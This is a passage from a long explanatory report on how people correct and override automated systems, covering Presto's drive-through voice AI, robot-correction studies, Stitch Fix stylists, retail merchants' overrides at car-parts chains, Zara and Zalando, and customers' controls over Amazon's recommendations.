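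The SEC described the advanced version of Presto Voice as requiring a human agent about 70 percent of the time. But Presto's press release, which Restaurant Dive quoted, said that workers could intervene before the AI had a chance to complete an order, which implies that many takeovers were unnecessary. If so, the 70 percent figure partly reflects how readily workers stepped in.

No published data on Presto's workers can settle this, but researchers have studied how people correct robots. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm to guide it. The robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of attempts for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the others.

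People supervising the good robot corrected 9.8 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0 percent for the poor one. They also stepped in earlier with the good robot. They missed 11.3 percent of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 2.8 percent with the good one. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

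This supports Lefevre in that people do interrupt machines needlessly, especially good ones, but the effect is too small to help him much. If Presto's workers had behaved like the participants with the good robot, 70 takeovers in 100 orders would mean that the AI was heading for failure on about 69 orders and that only about three of the takeovers were needless. Presto's workers may have been far quicker to interrupt, particularly if managers judged them on speed. But they would have had to behave very differently from the participants for needless interruptions to explain much of the 70 percent.

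Lefevre has a point in the second part of his claim, which is about learning. When a worker takes over, the AI's attempt ends, so nobody finds out whether it would have asked a sensible question or how the driver would have answered. But the firm can still learn from the difficult order, because the worker's entry shows the right way to handle it. The firm can also keep the AI running in the background and compare what it would have entered with what the worker chose.

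*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both early intervention and this kind of comparison, again with a robot arm. In the late condition, a person watched the robot and took over when it made an error or seemed about to. In the early condition, the person wore a headset that showed the robot's planned movement in the room, and could take over before the robot carried it out. The robot's software kept making predictions while the person was in control.

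The researchers trained models on these corrections in two ways. One was HG-DAgger, which copies the person's movements. The other also uses the movement that the person rejected. Let ℓ(*A*) measure how poorly a movement *A* fits the model's predictions, *A*⁺ be what the person did and *A*⁻ what the software would have done from the same position. Training then reduces

−log σ(β × [ℓ(*A*⁻) − ℓ(*A*⁺)])

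where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the training separates the two movements. The quantity shrinks as the model comes to favour the person's movement over its own rejected one. At a drive-through, the pair might be the worker's "no pickles in the burger, pickles on the side" and the AI's "no pickles".

The table gives the percentage of attempts at which the retrained robots succeeded. The mixed data combined two early sessions with three late ones.

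| Task | Copying: late | Copying: early | Copying: mixed | Preference: late | Preference: early | Preference: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 16 |
| Folding a towel | 48 | 40 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 20 |
| Cooking a carrot | 24 | 28 | 36 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 60 | 16 | 40 | 12 |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so a four-point difference is one attempt. With copying, early corrections had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. With the preference method, they did better on all four tasks. Early intervention didn't deprive these robots of useful lessons, at least when the system recorded what it would have done.

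The results from the mixed data give Lefevre some support. When robots learned by copying, mixed data worked better on every task than either kind alone, perhaps because late corrections also show a robot how to recover from a mistake. The mixture gave the worst results under the preference method, so a firm needs to know how it will train on the corrections before it decides when its workers should step in.

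When a person takes over can also be informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. People's actions after taking over were especially useful for inferring the robot's proper goal, while the robot's behaviour beforehand was better for predicting when someone would step in. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections weren't in the training data. But the study didn't retrain a robot, so it doesn't show that the extra information improves performance. The timing would have been uninformative in Presto's original version, because workers entered every order.

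All three studies concern robot arms. Drive-through customers, unlike the objects a robot arm handles, can lose patience or rephrase their requests. Remote workers also can't see the AI's next few sentences the way people wearing the headset could see the robot's planned movement. Presto could have tested Lefevre's claim directly by having workers wait, on a random sample of orders, until the AI finished or asked for help, then comparing models trained on those orders with models trained on orders where workers could step in at any time, but it has published no such test.

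### Pure AI

Presto's remedy was a new version called Pure AI, which had no remote workers. Lefevre said the company had changed the system's "confidence intervals" to let it continue for longer, which presumably means it lowered the confidence threshold. If the AI got stuck, it passed the order to a restaurant employee.

Presto warned the restaurants testing Pure AI that it would probably perform worse at first and then improve quickly. Lefevre later said Pure AI was significantly more efficient than the version with remote workers, but he declined to give numbers. Presto didn't answer Restaurant Dive's question about how it had made the system more autonomous. Greater efficiency could mean fewer paid workers, faster orders or fewer mistakes.

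Removing the remote workers left restaurant staff as the only people who could step in, so the old non-intervention rate now measured how often the AI completed orders without a worker's help. It also moved the work to a crew already busy with food and payments. The remote workers had been supplying the right answers, and without them, an order that the AI got wrong with confidence would produce a label only if the driver or an employee noticed.

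Wang and colleagues argue that a missed correction harms learning more than a needless one, because a model may treat an uncorrected failure as a success, while a needless correction still demonstrates an acceptable way to do the task. They didn't test this, because their robot followed a fixed programme, but the reasoning also applies to a drive-through. Presto could have had people check a random sample of recordings afterwards, as in DAgger's third step. This would have let the AI finish its hard cases and still given it the right answers, though drivers would have received the wrong meals when it made mistakes.

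Another possible explanation is that Presto cut the remote workers to save money, whatever their effect on learning. In February 2024 the company reported substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business, and by March it had made two rounds of layoffs. Lefevre described human-supported AI as accurate but costly, and full autonomy as less accurate.

Presto survived, and Fox News' *Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers* reports that Dairy Queen is introducing Presto's voice system at some restaurants after trials in 2025. A Presto spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the system processes about 90 percent of orders accurately. This is another company figure, and it does not show how many of those orders a person helped with.

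### Drive-through voice systems in 2026

The most useful outside measurements come from Intouch Insight, which sells restaurant chains audits carried out by people posing as customers. For its *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), these shoppers made 120 visits in June and July to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The software took at least part of the order on 92 visits and handled 77 orders from beginning to end.

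It therefore finished 84 percent of the orders it began, or 64 percent of all the orders the shoppers placed. According to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*, QSR Magazine's 2026 report found that AI completed 40 percent of orders at the same chains without employee intervention, double the previous year's rate. That figure can't be derived from Intouch's counts, so QSR Magazine may have used a broader definition of intervention.

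None of these figures would reveal remote workers, because a mystery shopper can hear an employee break into the conversation but can't detect somebody abroad typing in the order. Presto's original version, in which people entered everything, could have scored very well on such a test.

Intouch reports that 90.8 percent of orders at the AI locations were accurate, up from 82.5 percent in 2025. The average for all 13 chains in its main study was 89.3 percent. The 90.8 percent figure appears to include the 28 visits on which the AI took no part of the order, because it matches 109 orders out of all 120 visits, and no whole number of orders out of the other 92 gives that result. The improvement since 2025 is also uncertain, because with 120 visits in each year, a gap of eight points could just about be due to chance.

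The 2025 data suggest that employees catch errors. MediaPost reports accuracy of 83 percent for AI orders that year, 87 percent for the comparison group, and 90 percent for AI orders on which employees helped. Those assisted orders were probably harder than average, which would make the difference more impressive, because Intouch Insight linked the AI's lower accuracy mainly to customised orders, and these often needed a person. However, if employees helped with about a fifth of the orders, the 90 percent figure is based on only about two dozen orders.

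A low intervention rate can be a bad sign. In its 2025 study of new ordering technology, Intouch Insight found that 22 percent of AI-led orders needed an employee. One unnamed chain had a rate of only 3 percent, but its accuracy was 11 percentage points below the benchmark. The chain is almost certainly Bojangles, since The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives rates of 3 percent for Bojangles, 30 percent for Taco Bell and 33 percent for Wendy's, which average 22 percent. The Next Web presents the 3 percent as a success for Bojangles' supplier, Hi Auto, the company behind Presto's first units. It could equally mean that employees weren't stepping in when they should have.

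Bojangles now has the system at nearly 500 restaurants and plans to add about 100 more by mid-2027. Keefner (2026), in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru*, warns that the published success rate of about 98 percent is the companies' own figure and should not be confused with verified accuracy or with the share of orders completed without a person. He also describes less visible human work in the first month, when people reportedly added about 550 entries to the ordering system to cover requests that customers had made. Without such entries, an order can fail even when the speech model correctly recognises a request such as "half the sauce".

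Taco Bell has expanded faster. Its system, from the Greek company Omilia, was running at more than 890 restaurants when the companies announced a new agreement in 2026. By November it had passed 900, and the chain planned to reach 1,500 by the end of the year, according to *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026). Taco Bell's parent company reports a 6 percent rise in drive-through satisfaction, and average bills are large enough to lift sales by about 1.5 percent. Omilia's announcement covers speed, complaints and staff retention but gives no accuracy or intervention rate. Higher bills aren't evidence of accuracy either, since errors can raise them. One of Intouch's shoppers asked for chilli instead of fries in a combo meal and paid for both.

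Other chains have been more hesitant. McDonald's ended a trial with IBM in 2024, removing the system from more than 100 restaurants after videos of its mistakes spread online. It has since returned with a new voice system, and Fortune (2026) reports that it is working with Google on AI. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend* reports that Chick-fil-A has refused to use voice AI at the speaker, and that its chief executive told CNBC he wanted hospitality to remain "human to human".

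Burger King is still testing voice ordering at 50 to 70 restaurants but is building a way for customers to choose a person instead. One of its vice-presidents said that some drivers had left because they didn't want to talk to a bot, according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. These failures don't appear in the accuracy or intervention rates, because there is no order to check when a driver leaves before ordering.

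## Stylists and merchants who can change the algorithm's choice

At Stitch Fix, an American company that sends its clients boxes of clothes, software picks out items that might suit a client, and a stylist decides which of them to send. Presto's workers had a right answer to aim for because drivers said what they wanted, but a Stitch Fix client may not know what she wants until she tries it on. Managers elsewhere in retail can similarly override software's decisions about stock and prices, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether these overrides make money.

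### How Stitch Fix fills a box

A new Stitch Fix client answers a long quiz about her taste, needs and size. Software then narrows the stock to a list for her, one of 1,700 stylists picks items from it, and the company ships them in a box called a Fix. The client has three days to decide what to buy and what to send back, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Why Stitch Fix is Focusing on its Human Stylists*. INFORMS (2022), a professional society for operations research, described a preview in which some clients see ten items before shipping and choose up to five.

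Sarah Funderburk, who runs styling at Stitch Fix, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the software can sift hundreds of thousands of items, while the stylist coordinates an outfit and handles the subtler parts of a request. An older NVIDIA blog post also describes the stylist as a check on the algorithm, who judges whether a piece strays too far.

A stylist can reject a bad item on the list, but she can't easily add a good one that the software left out. In Funderburk's example, once a client says she dislikes yellow, the stylist should never see a yellow item unless yellow comes into fashion. If the client has since changed her mind, the stylist may never find out. Another algorithm chooses the warehouse, partly to save on transport, and the stylist can presumably send only what that warehouse holds.

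### What the model learns from a returned jumper

According to NVIDIA, stylists and algorithms both use the client's feedback on each Fix to get a better sense of her style. Her reasons matter as much as her decisions. If the model records only that she returned a blue jumper, it may start to rank blue, jumpers or the brand lower. If she explains that the sleeves were too short, the model should change its estimate of her size but not of her colour preferences. If she found the jumper too expensive, she might keep a cheaper one like it.

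Even the best explanation covers only the items that went into the box, so when a stylist replaces the software's first choice, nobody finds out whether the client would have kept it. The same problem arises in pricing. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises research by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, who found that managers' overrides change the demand signals the algorithm learns from. For example, if a manager always cuts a €20 shirt to €15, the algorithm gets no data on how many would have sold at €20.

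Stitch Fix also asks its stylists for labels directly. According to its engineering blog, it did so when it began recommending whole outfits to about 4 million clients, because it had no suitable data on what makes an outfit good for a particular person (Stitch Fix, 2022). A sales record can show that somebody bought a skirt and a shirt, but not whether the two look good together.

These labels are expert opinions, unlike the count of yogurts in Amazon's footage, and two good stylists could reasonably disagree about them. Training a model on them also makes the stylist's review a less independent check. The model will tend to suggest what stylists like, so its suggestions will look right to the stylist who reviews them, whether or not they suit the client.

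### The stylist's changing job

Most public information about the stylist's current role comes from Stitch Fix itself. eTail's *Technology as an Engine for Human Connection* reports a 2025 conference talk in which Noah Zamansky, a vice-president, described a Style Assistant that the company was testing. A client could describe what she needed in ordinary language, such as clothes for a business trip to Boston, and the software would generate pictures and write a request note for her stylist. Clients and stylists could also message each other in near real time, and the stylist could add items to the box during the conversation. AI also drafts the personal notes that stylists send, according to Retail TouchPoints' *The Iron Man Suit of Fashion*.

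The software therefore now helps to word the client's request, shortlists the clothes and drafts the stylist's message. Stitch Fix's chief executive, Matt Baer, said in an interview with Parisi (2026), *Stitch Fix CEO Matt Baer on why AI can supplement*, that AI can supplement stylists but not replace them. ClickZ's *Why Stitch Fix Is Doubling Down on Human Stylists* reports that Zamansky made a similar case at another conference that year.

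Stylists have given a different account. One told Retail Dive that the algorithm was "often (usually) selecting all of the items for the Preview", and objected that clients were still paying a $20 styling fee, believing that a person was always involved. Others complained of previews with ten accessories, or one garment in ten colours. Their account is compatible with the INFORMS description, in which the mix of algorithms and stylists behind a preview depends on a variety of factors.

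Similar complaints go back to 2021, when about 1,500 stylists, roughly a third of the total, left after a change to their working hours. According to a repost of an article from The Verge, some told BuzzFeed that the algorithm was choosing every item in more orders, leaving the stylist only to write a note or step in after a complaint. These stylists had quarrelled with the company and each saw only part of its operations, so their accounts don't establish how common such orders were. But they had no product to sell, and stylists who spoke to different reporters described the same practice.

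Neither side's account shows whether clients are better off with the stylist's choices. Stitch Fix could test this by randomly assigning clients to receive either the software's unaltered picks or a stylist's picks, then comparing what they kept. Retailers have run similar experiments on their merchants.

### Car parts: two experiments with opposite results

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule the software and keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in about 15 percent of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest.

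The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This makes sense if merchants know things that haven't yet reached the sales data. A merchant might realise that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part fails. For a part that has sold for ten years, the data probably already reflects most of what she knows.

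A later experiment, also at a car parts chain, had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), the same two researchers and Dayton Steele found that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with automation alone. These merchants changed the sales forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, which still calculated how much to stock and where.

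That difference could explain the opposite results. A merchant who expects a part to sell well can raise the forecast and leave the software to weigh storage costs against lost sales, which it does better. Laboratory evidence supports this explanation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which surveys 39 papers in the journal Management Science, describes a method in which managers give a forecast, which is corrected for known biases and then used to calculate the order. In eight experiments, these orders did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. But the two car-parts experiments also differed in their products and decisions, so they can't prove that the place of the override caused the opposite results.

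The web appendix to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's later experiment, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, shows that the benefits were uneven. For new, growing products, which made up only 3 percent of the total, the merchants cut the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and demand) by about 61 percent. For established products, the merchants adjusted about four forecasts in five, and the average error hardly changed.

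Most of the profit gain also came from a few products. If the researchers' estimates hold for the whole range, the 10 percent of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 66 percent of the total gain, and the top 30 percent accounted for 107 percent. The second figure exceeds 100 because merchants lost money on some of the lower-earning products. The retailer could therefore have earned slightly more, with far less work, by letting merchants adjust only the top 30 percent. The researchers found this cut-off in the same data they used to estimate the gain, so it would need to be tested on new data.

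Merchants probably took more care over products that mattered, which is one explanation the paper suggests. The others are that people add more where the algorithm has little history to work with and where the supplier is large.

### Why Zara's managers ignored good advice

The fashion chain Zara introduced software that recommended prices for its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised sale revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue and expected them to follow the recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed seven sales between 2010 and 2013 and found that many managers didn't follow them.

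In the winter sale of 2010, which covered 56 countries, managers responsible for Zara's own stores followed the software's recommendations on 61.0 percent of prices, compared with 46.4 percent for managers of franchises. When they deviated, both groups usually set a lower price than the software recommended, and often cut a price that it had recommended leaving unchanged.

Their old rule of thumb explains much of this. Before the software arrived, managers estimated how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales, and cut the price if it would outlast the sale. That clears the shelves but can bring in less money. If a shop could sell 60 of its 100 shirts at €20 or all of them at €10, the higher price would leave 40 unsold but bring in €1,200 instead of €1,000. Managers kept following the old rule after the software arrived. In the countries with Zara's own stores, each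 additional week of remaining stock made a manager 0.9 percentage points more likely to deviate.

Managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to deviate with each extra price they had to set in a product group, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The franchise effect is statistically weak, but it fits the common worry that busy people let the machine decide. The own-store managers seem to have responded to the pressure by returning to a familiar habit, so a heavy workload doesn't always produce automation bias.

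In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers on screen how much revenue they were earning relative to the value of their initial stock, but adherence didn't change noticeably. A year later, it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year for comparison, and adherence at franchises rose by about 9.5 points relative to Zara's own stores.

Every country got the new screens at once, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the own-store managers as a comparison group, although these managers had helped to improve the software. They found that adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, since people with unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average.

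Higher adherence is useful only if the overrides people stop making were bad ones. Revenue improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study doesn't estimate what each override earned or lost.

### Zalando's test of individual price cuts

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in part of the range can lower the price further by proposing a discount, which is the same for every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando secretly blocked some of these proposals. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

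The researchers used the algorithm's forecasts to rank the managers' proposals by expected profit margin compared with the algorithm's own price, and included only the worse half in the pilot. Over 15 days in 12 countries, they randomly allowed some of these price cuts and blocked others. Blocking them reduced revenue by 60 percent but raised profit by 237 percent. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profits started low, and some of these products were losing money.

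The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked price cuts regardless of their quality. Among the products for which managers had proposed cuts, blocking reduced revenue by 38 percent and had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. But blocking the half of the cuts that the forecasts rated more highly lowered profit, so those cuts would have raised it.

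Zalando could therefore have software check its managers' overrides and block the least promising ones. But a manager may cut a price because she has noticed a trend that the forecasts missed, and software using the same forecasts could then block some of her best ideas. The ranking still separated good cuts from bad ones on average. The experiments' two weeks of profit data could also make the algorithm look better than it is, because blocking a discount leaves Zalando with more stock, which it may have to sell more cheaply later.

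All of these studies measure ordinary decisions, but a firm may keep human overrides mainly for rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million and another that offered thousands of products for a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. An employee who stopped one such mistake could make up for many poor overrides. She wouldn't need permission to change every price, since a simple rule could send her the absurd ones.

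### The average over 106 experiments

The broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, as Martech Zone reports. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of the better one working alone.

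The average covers very different tasks. Combinations of people and AI tended to fall short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They also did well where people were already better than the AI. A person who is better than the machine overall is probably also better at telling when to trust it.

A stylist makes a decision when choosing five items from a list, but putting together an outfit and writing to the client about it are closer to creation. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't give a clear prediction for Stitch Fix.

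Its experiments also ended months after ChatGPT appeared, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. Better models could make the problem worse, because a person has less to add when the machine is already right. They could also ease it if people find it easier to question a machine that can explain itself. Newer field evidence is mixed. The Management Science survey describes an experiment in which people working with an algorithm judged loan applications better than either did alone, in all four conditions. The gain was largest when evaluators treated contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it.

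### When an override adds value

An override helps when the person knows something the model doesn't and can tell that it matters in this case. People often have the knowledge but misjudge when to use it. According to the Management Science survey, Balakrishnan and colleagues found in three forecasting experiments that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight regardless of what they know.

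Suppose the software at a food shop predicts that 100 jars of honey will sell, an employee guesses 200, and she always settles on the midpoint, 150. If she guessed 200 because she knows about a food festival that the software has no data on, and 200 jars sell, she has trusted the software too much. If she has no such knowledge and 100 sell, she has trusted it too little. Always averaging the two numbers can therefore produce both automation bias and excessive overriding, so telling her to trust the software more, or less, would fix one mistake and worsen the other. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped because they could then work out whether its prediction already reflected what they knew.

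The example of the employee who packs coffee beans for the railway kiosk shows how much harm this can do. Suppose she packs 1,000 bags, and for 100 of them she has relevant information that the software lacks, such as that a delivery was stale. For those 100 bags, customers would like 20 percent of the software's choices and 70 percent of hers. For the other 900, they would like 60 percent of the software's choices and 50 percent of hers.

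| What the employee does | Bags she overrides | Customers who like their coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 560 |
| Overrides only when she knows something extra | 100 | 610 |
| Overrides those 100 and 600 others | 700 | 550 |
| Chooses every bag herself | 1,000 | 520 |

She is very good at the 100 difficult cases, and overriding the software only on those would please 50 more customers. But every ten needless overrides leave one fewer customer satisfied on average, so 600 of them lose 60. Together, she and the software do worse than the software alone, but better than she would alone.

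Each useful override gains half a satisfied customer, five times what a needless one loses. If *q* is the share of her overrides for which she really knows something extra, overriding pays when

*q* × 0.5 > (1 − *q*) × 0.1

which means that *q* has to be above one in six. In the third row it is one in seven. A manager who looked only at her best decisions would conclude that she should override more.

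For prices and forecasts, the size of the change matters as well as how often people make one. Kesavan and colleagues set out the condition in their appendix. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, the variance of the final error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchant's adjustments add var(η) to the error because people aren't consistent. They remove error only if cov(ε, η) is negative, meaning that the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments help overall only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), so a merchant who usually moves forecasts in the right direction can still make them worse.

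Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, the merchant's adjustments have one of 8, and the correlation between them is −0.3. Her adjustments raise the variance of the errors from 100 to 116. If she makes the same adjustments at half the size, with no change in what she knows, the variance falls to 92. In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,769.

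### What carries over to personal recommendations

None of these retail tools was personalised. The car-parts software stocked stores, Zara priced groups of clothes for whole countries, and Zalando charged every customer in a country the same price. One merchant's decision affected thousands of sales, so researchers could measure its effect on profit fairly precisely. A stylist's effect is harder to measure because each choice affects one client, who might keep a jumper for reasons unrelated to the stylist's skill.

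As with new car parts, human changes probably help most when the software has little relevant history to go on, which is the case for new clients and those whose lives have just changed. A client who mentions a pregnancy or a new job gives the stylist information that isn't in her past purchases. If a client has bought the same style of jeans for five years, a stylist who likes variety may do more harm than good. Stitch Fix could test this by comparing what the two kinds of client keep, with and without a stylist's changes.

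The Style Assistant may reduce this advantage, because once a client types her plans into the software, a model could also use them to rank the clothes. To keep an advantage, the stylist would then have to interpret the request better than the model does, or learn more by talking to the client.

Stylists might also be good for business without choosing better clothes. The Management Science survey describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues on financial advice, in which a human adviser's involvement did not change the quality of the AI's advice but made customers considerably more willing to follow it. The customers benefited because they made worthwhile investments they would otherwise have avoided. If clients respond to clothing choices the same way, they may keep more of a box because they believe a person chose it. A higher share of kept items would then be poor evidence of the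 stylist's judgment, and it would matter a good deal whether she had chosen anything in the box.

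## Customers who correct their own recommendations

Customers often already know what they want, which a stylist would have to work out. Amazon lets customers correct its recommendations by excluding a purchase, rejecting a suggestion or turning off much of the personalisation. Most customers may never use these controls. In a survey from around 2016, only about 8 percent of participants had used the feature for correcting the reasons behind a recommendation.

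### What Amazon's controls can change

EU competition rules require Amazon to describe how it profiles customers (Amazon, 2026). Amazon applies fixed rules, for example to recommend new products to people who have bought a certain number of items in a category. It also uses models that predict what a customer will want, based on data such as purchases, searches, returns and pages viewed.

A purchase is ambiguous evidence of taste because the customer may have bought the item for someone else. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, give presents as a typical example of how a recommender gets somebody wrong. Suppose Ana, the coffee kiosk's regular customer, also uses a large online shop. She has bought a coffee grinder, running shoes and a toy dinosaur for her nephew, and looked at five other toys before choosing the dinosaur. A simple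 recommender could score a product *j* by adding up its similarity to each item *i* in her record:

score(*j*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *s*(*i*, *j*)

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between the two products, from 0 to 1, based on how often the same people buy both. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1 for a purchase and 0.2 for a page view. If a toy volcano has a similarity of 0.9 to the dinosaur Ana bought and to each of the five toys she viewed, it scores 0.9 + (5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 1.8. The table compares her options.

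| What Ana does | Toy volcano | Toy rocket | Coffee filters | Running socks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Marks the volcano "Not interested" | hidden | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gives the dinosaur five stars | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Excludes the dinosaur | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Excludes the dinosaur and clears the page views | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If "Not interested" hides only the volcano, the rocket takes its place. Excluding the dinosaur deals with one cause. Amazon's help page *Improve Your Recommendations* offers a switch for this, labelled "Use this item for recommendations". But the volcano would still come first because of the toys Ana looked at. Popular Science advises customers to clear items from their browsing history too, such as Lego they viewed while shopping for children's presents.

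Popular Science also describes a way to rate past purchases, an option that Amazon's help page doesn't list. Ratings are a poor way to correct recommendations based on a gift. Ana may give the dinosaur five stars because her nephew loves it. Under the table's assumptions, that rating raises the toy's weight to 1.5, so she sees even more toy recommendations.

Amazon doesn't publish its formulas. Many recommenders are far harder to correct than this one because they represent each customer as a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so there may be no entry for "toys" that Ana could delete.

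Mistakes can also last, because Amazon keeps the profiles it creates for up to 13 months. That is long enough for a present bought one Christmas to influence suggestions the next. Amazon can keep the purchase records for longer, so a new profile could repeat the old mistake unless the customer has excluded the purchase.

Customers can also opt out of recommendations based on profiling. Amazon can still show them products from their wish list, or products that people often buy with the one on screen. Opting out removes the toy recommendations, but also the useful ones based on the grinder. In its report, Amazon keeps the number of people who have opted out confidential.

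### Asking why a product appeared

When a recommendation is labelled "Because you bought a toy dinosaur" rather than "Recommended for you", the customer can see which purchase to exclude. Jannach and colleagues describe an Amazon feature that shows which earlier products led to a recommendation. The customer can respond that she already owns the recommended item, isn't interested in it, or doesn't want Amazon to base recommendations on the earlier product.

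An explanation helps customers correct a recommendation only if it gives the real reason for it. Some recommenders are so complex that developers generate a plausible justification separately. The software might find that people who buy dinosaurs often buy volcanoes and give that as the reason, although a different model chose the volcano on other grounds. If Ana then excludes the dinosaur, the software may keep recommending the volcano. The justification can still help her decide whether to buy it.

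How easily customers can spot a bad recommendation depends on what its explanation contains. Jannach and colleagues summarise a laboratory study in which 105 people rated recommended films after seeing only an explanation, then unknowingly rated the same films again with full details and a trailer. People who had seen a cloud of keywords about a film's content gave it nearly the same rating both times. Those who had seen only how many other viewers liked it tended to rate it too highly at first. A shop that explains its suggestions by their popularity may therefore sell more but make bad suggestions harder for customers to spot.

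Researchers had paid little attention to correction when Jannach and colleagues wrote their chapter. In a review of more than 200 papers on explanations in recommenders and similar systems, only seven focused on letting people tell the system it was wrong.

### Why few people used the controls

Jannach and two other researchers surveyed two groups of people about Amazon's feature. The first group saw a screenshot of the feature and answered 15 questions, including whether they knew about it, understood it and found it useful. The second group later saw the same screenshot and explained why they would or wouldn't use the feature.

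More than 90 percent of the first group knew that they could influence their recommendations in some way. Only 20 percent knew about the page with the explanations and controls, and about 8 percent had used the feature. About 75 percent found the option to exclude a purchase very clear or could guess what it meant, so confusing wording wasn't the main obstacle. On average, participants thought the option seemed useful but had little intention of using it.

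About two in five people who knew about the page had tried the feature, assuming that everyone who had tried it knew about the page. Making the page easier to find might have led many more people to try the feature, though probably fewer than this ratio suggests, because people who find such pages are likely to care more about their recommendations.

In the second group, about a third said they weren't interested in recommendations at all. About a quarter thought that correcting them was too much effort, and another quarter feared bad consequences, such as changes to their profile that they couldn't reverse. Privacy concerns put off 19 percent. Jannach and colleagues suggest an undo function, which would address the fear of permanent damage but not the lack of interest.

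The chapter gives no sample sizes, so it is unclear how precise these percentages are. Amazon has also changed its shop considerably since then. The reasons still seem plausible, and Amazon could easily find out how many customers use its controls today.

### "Like this, but cheaper"

Critiquing asks less of the customer. She doesn't have to find a settings page or describe her tastes in general, only to say what is wrong with the product in front of her. Suppose Ana wants to buy her sister a coffee grinder:

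1. The shop shows her an electric grinder for $120.
2. Ana asks for something cheaper. Among the grinders below $120, the software finds the one most similar to the first in other respects, which costs $70.
3. Ana reads that it is loud and asks for something quieter. The software looks for the quieter grinder most similar to the $70 one, and shows her one for $85.
4. She buys it, or makes another critique.

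Jannach and colleagues point out that people find critiquing easy to understand and see the effect of each correction immediately. But it can take many steps. If each critique rules out half of the remaining products, getting from 64 grinders to one takes six critiques. Combined critiques such as "cheaper and quieter" could each rule out three-quarters, which would reduce this to three. But they take more thought, and if quiet grinders tend to be expensive, there may be nothing left to show.

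Designers also have to decide how strictly the software should apply an earlier critique. If it never shows Ana anything above $120, she won't see a much quieter grinder for $122, although she might gladly pay the extra two dollars. The software could weigh price against other features, or tell her about the quieter grinder and let her raise the limit.

Amazon's "Help Me Decide" feature comes close to offering ready-made critiques. When a customer has looked at several similar products, it recommends one and explains the choice by referring to her earlier purchases and preferences. Amazon says she can then look at a budget option or an upgrade. Unlike full critiquing, this doesn't let her say which product feature bothers her.

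### Changing today's results or the stored profile

Ana asked for a cheaper grinder because she was buying for her sister. If the shop stored this as a lasting preference for cheap goods, her correction would cause the same kind of error as the toy dinosaur. The software needs to distinguish corrections that apply to one search from those that apply to her future shopping.

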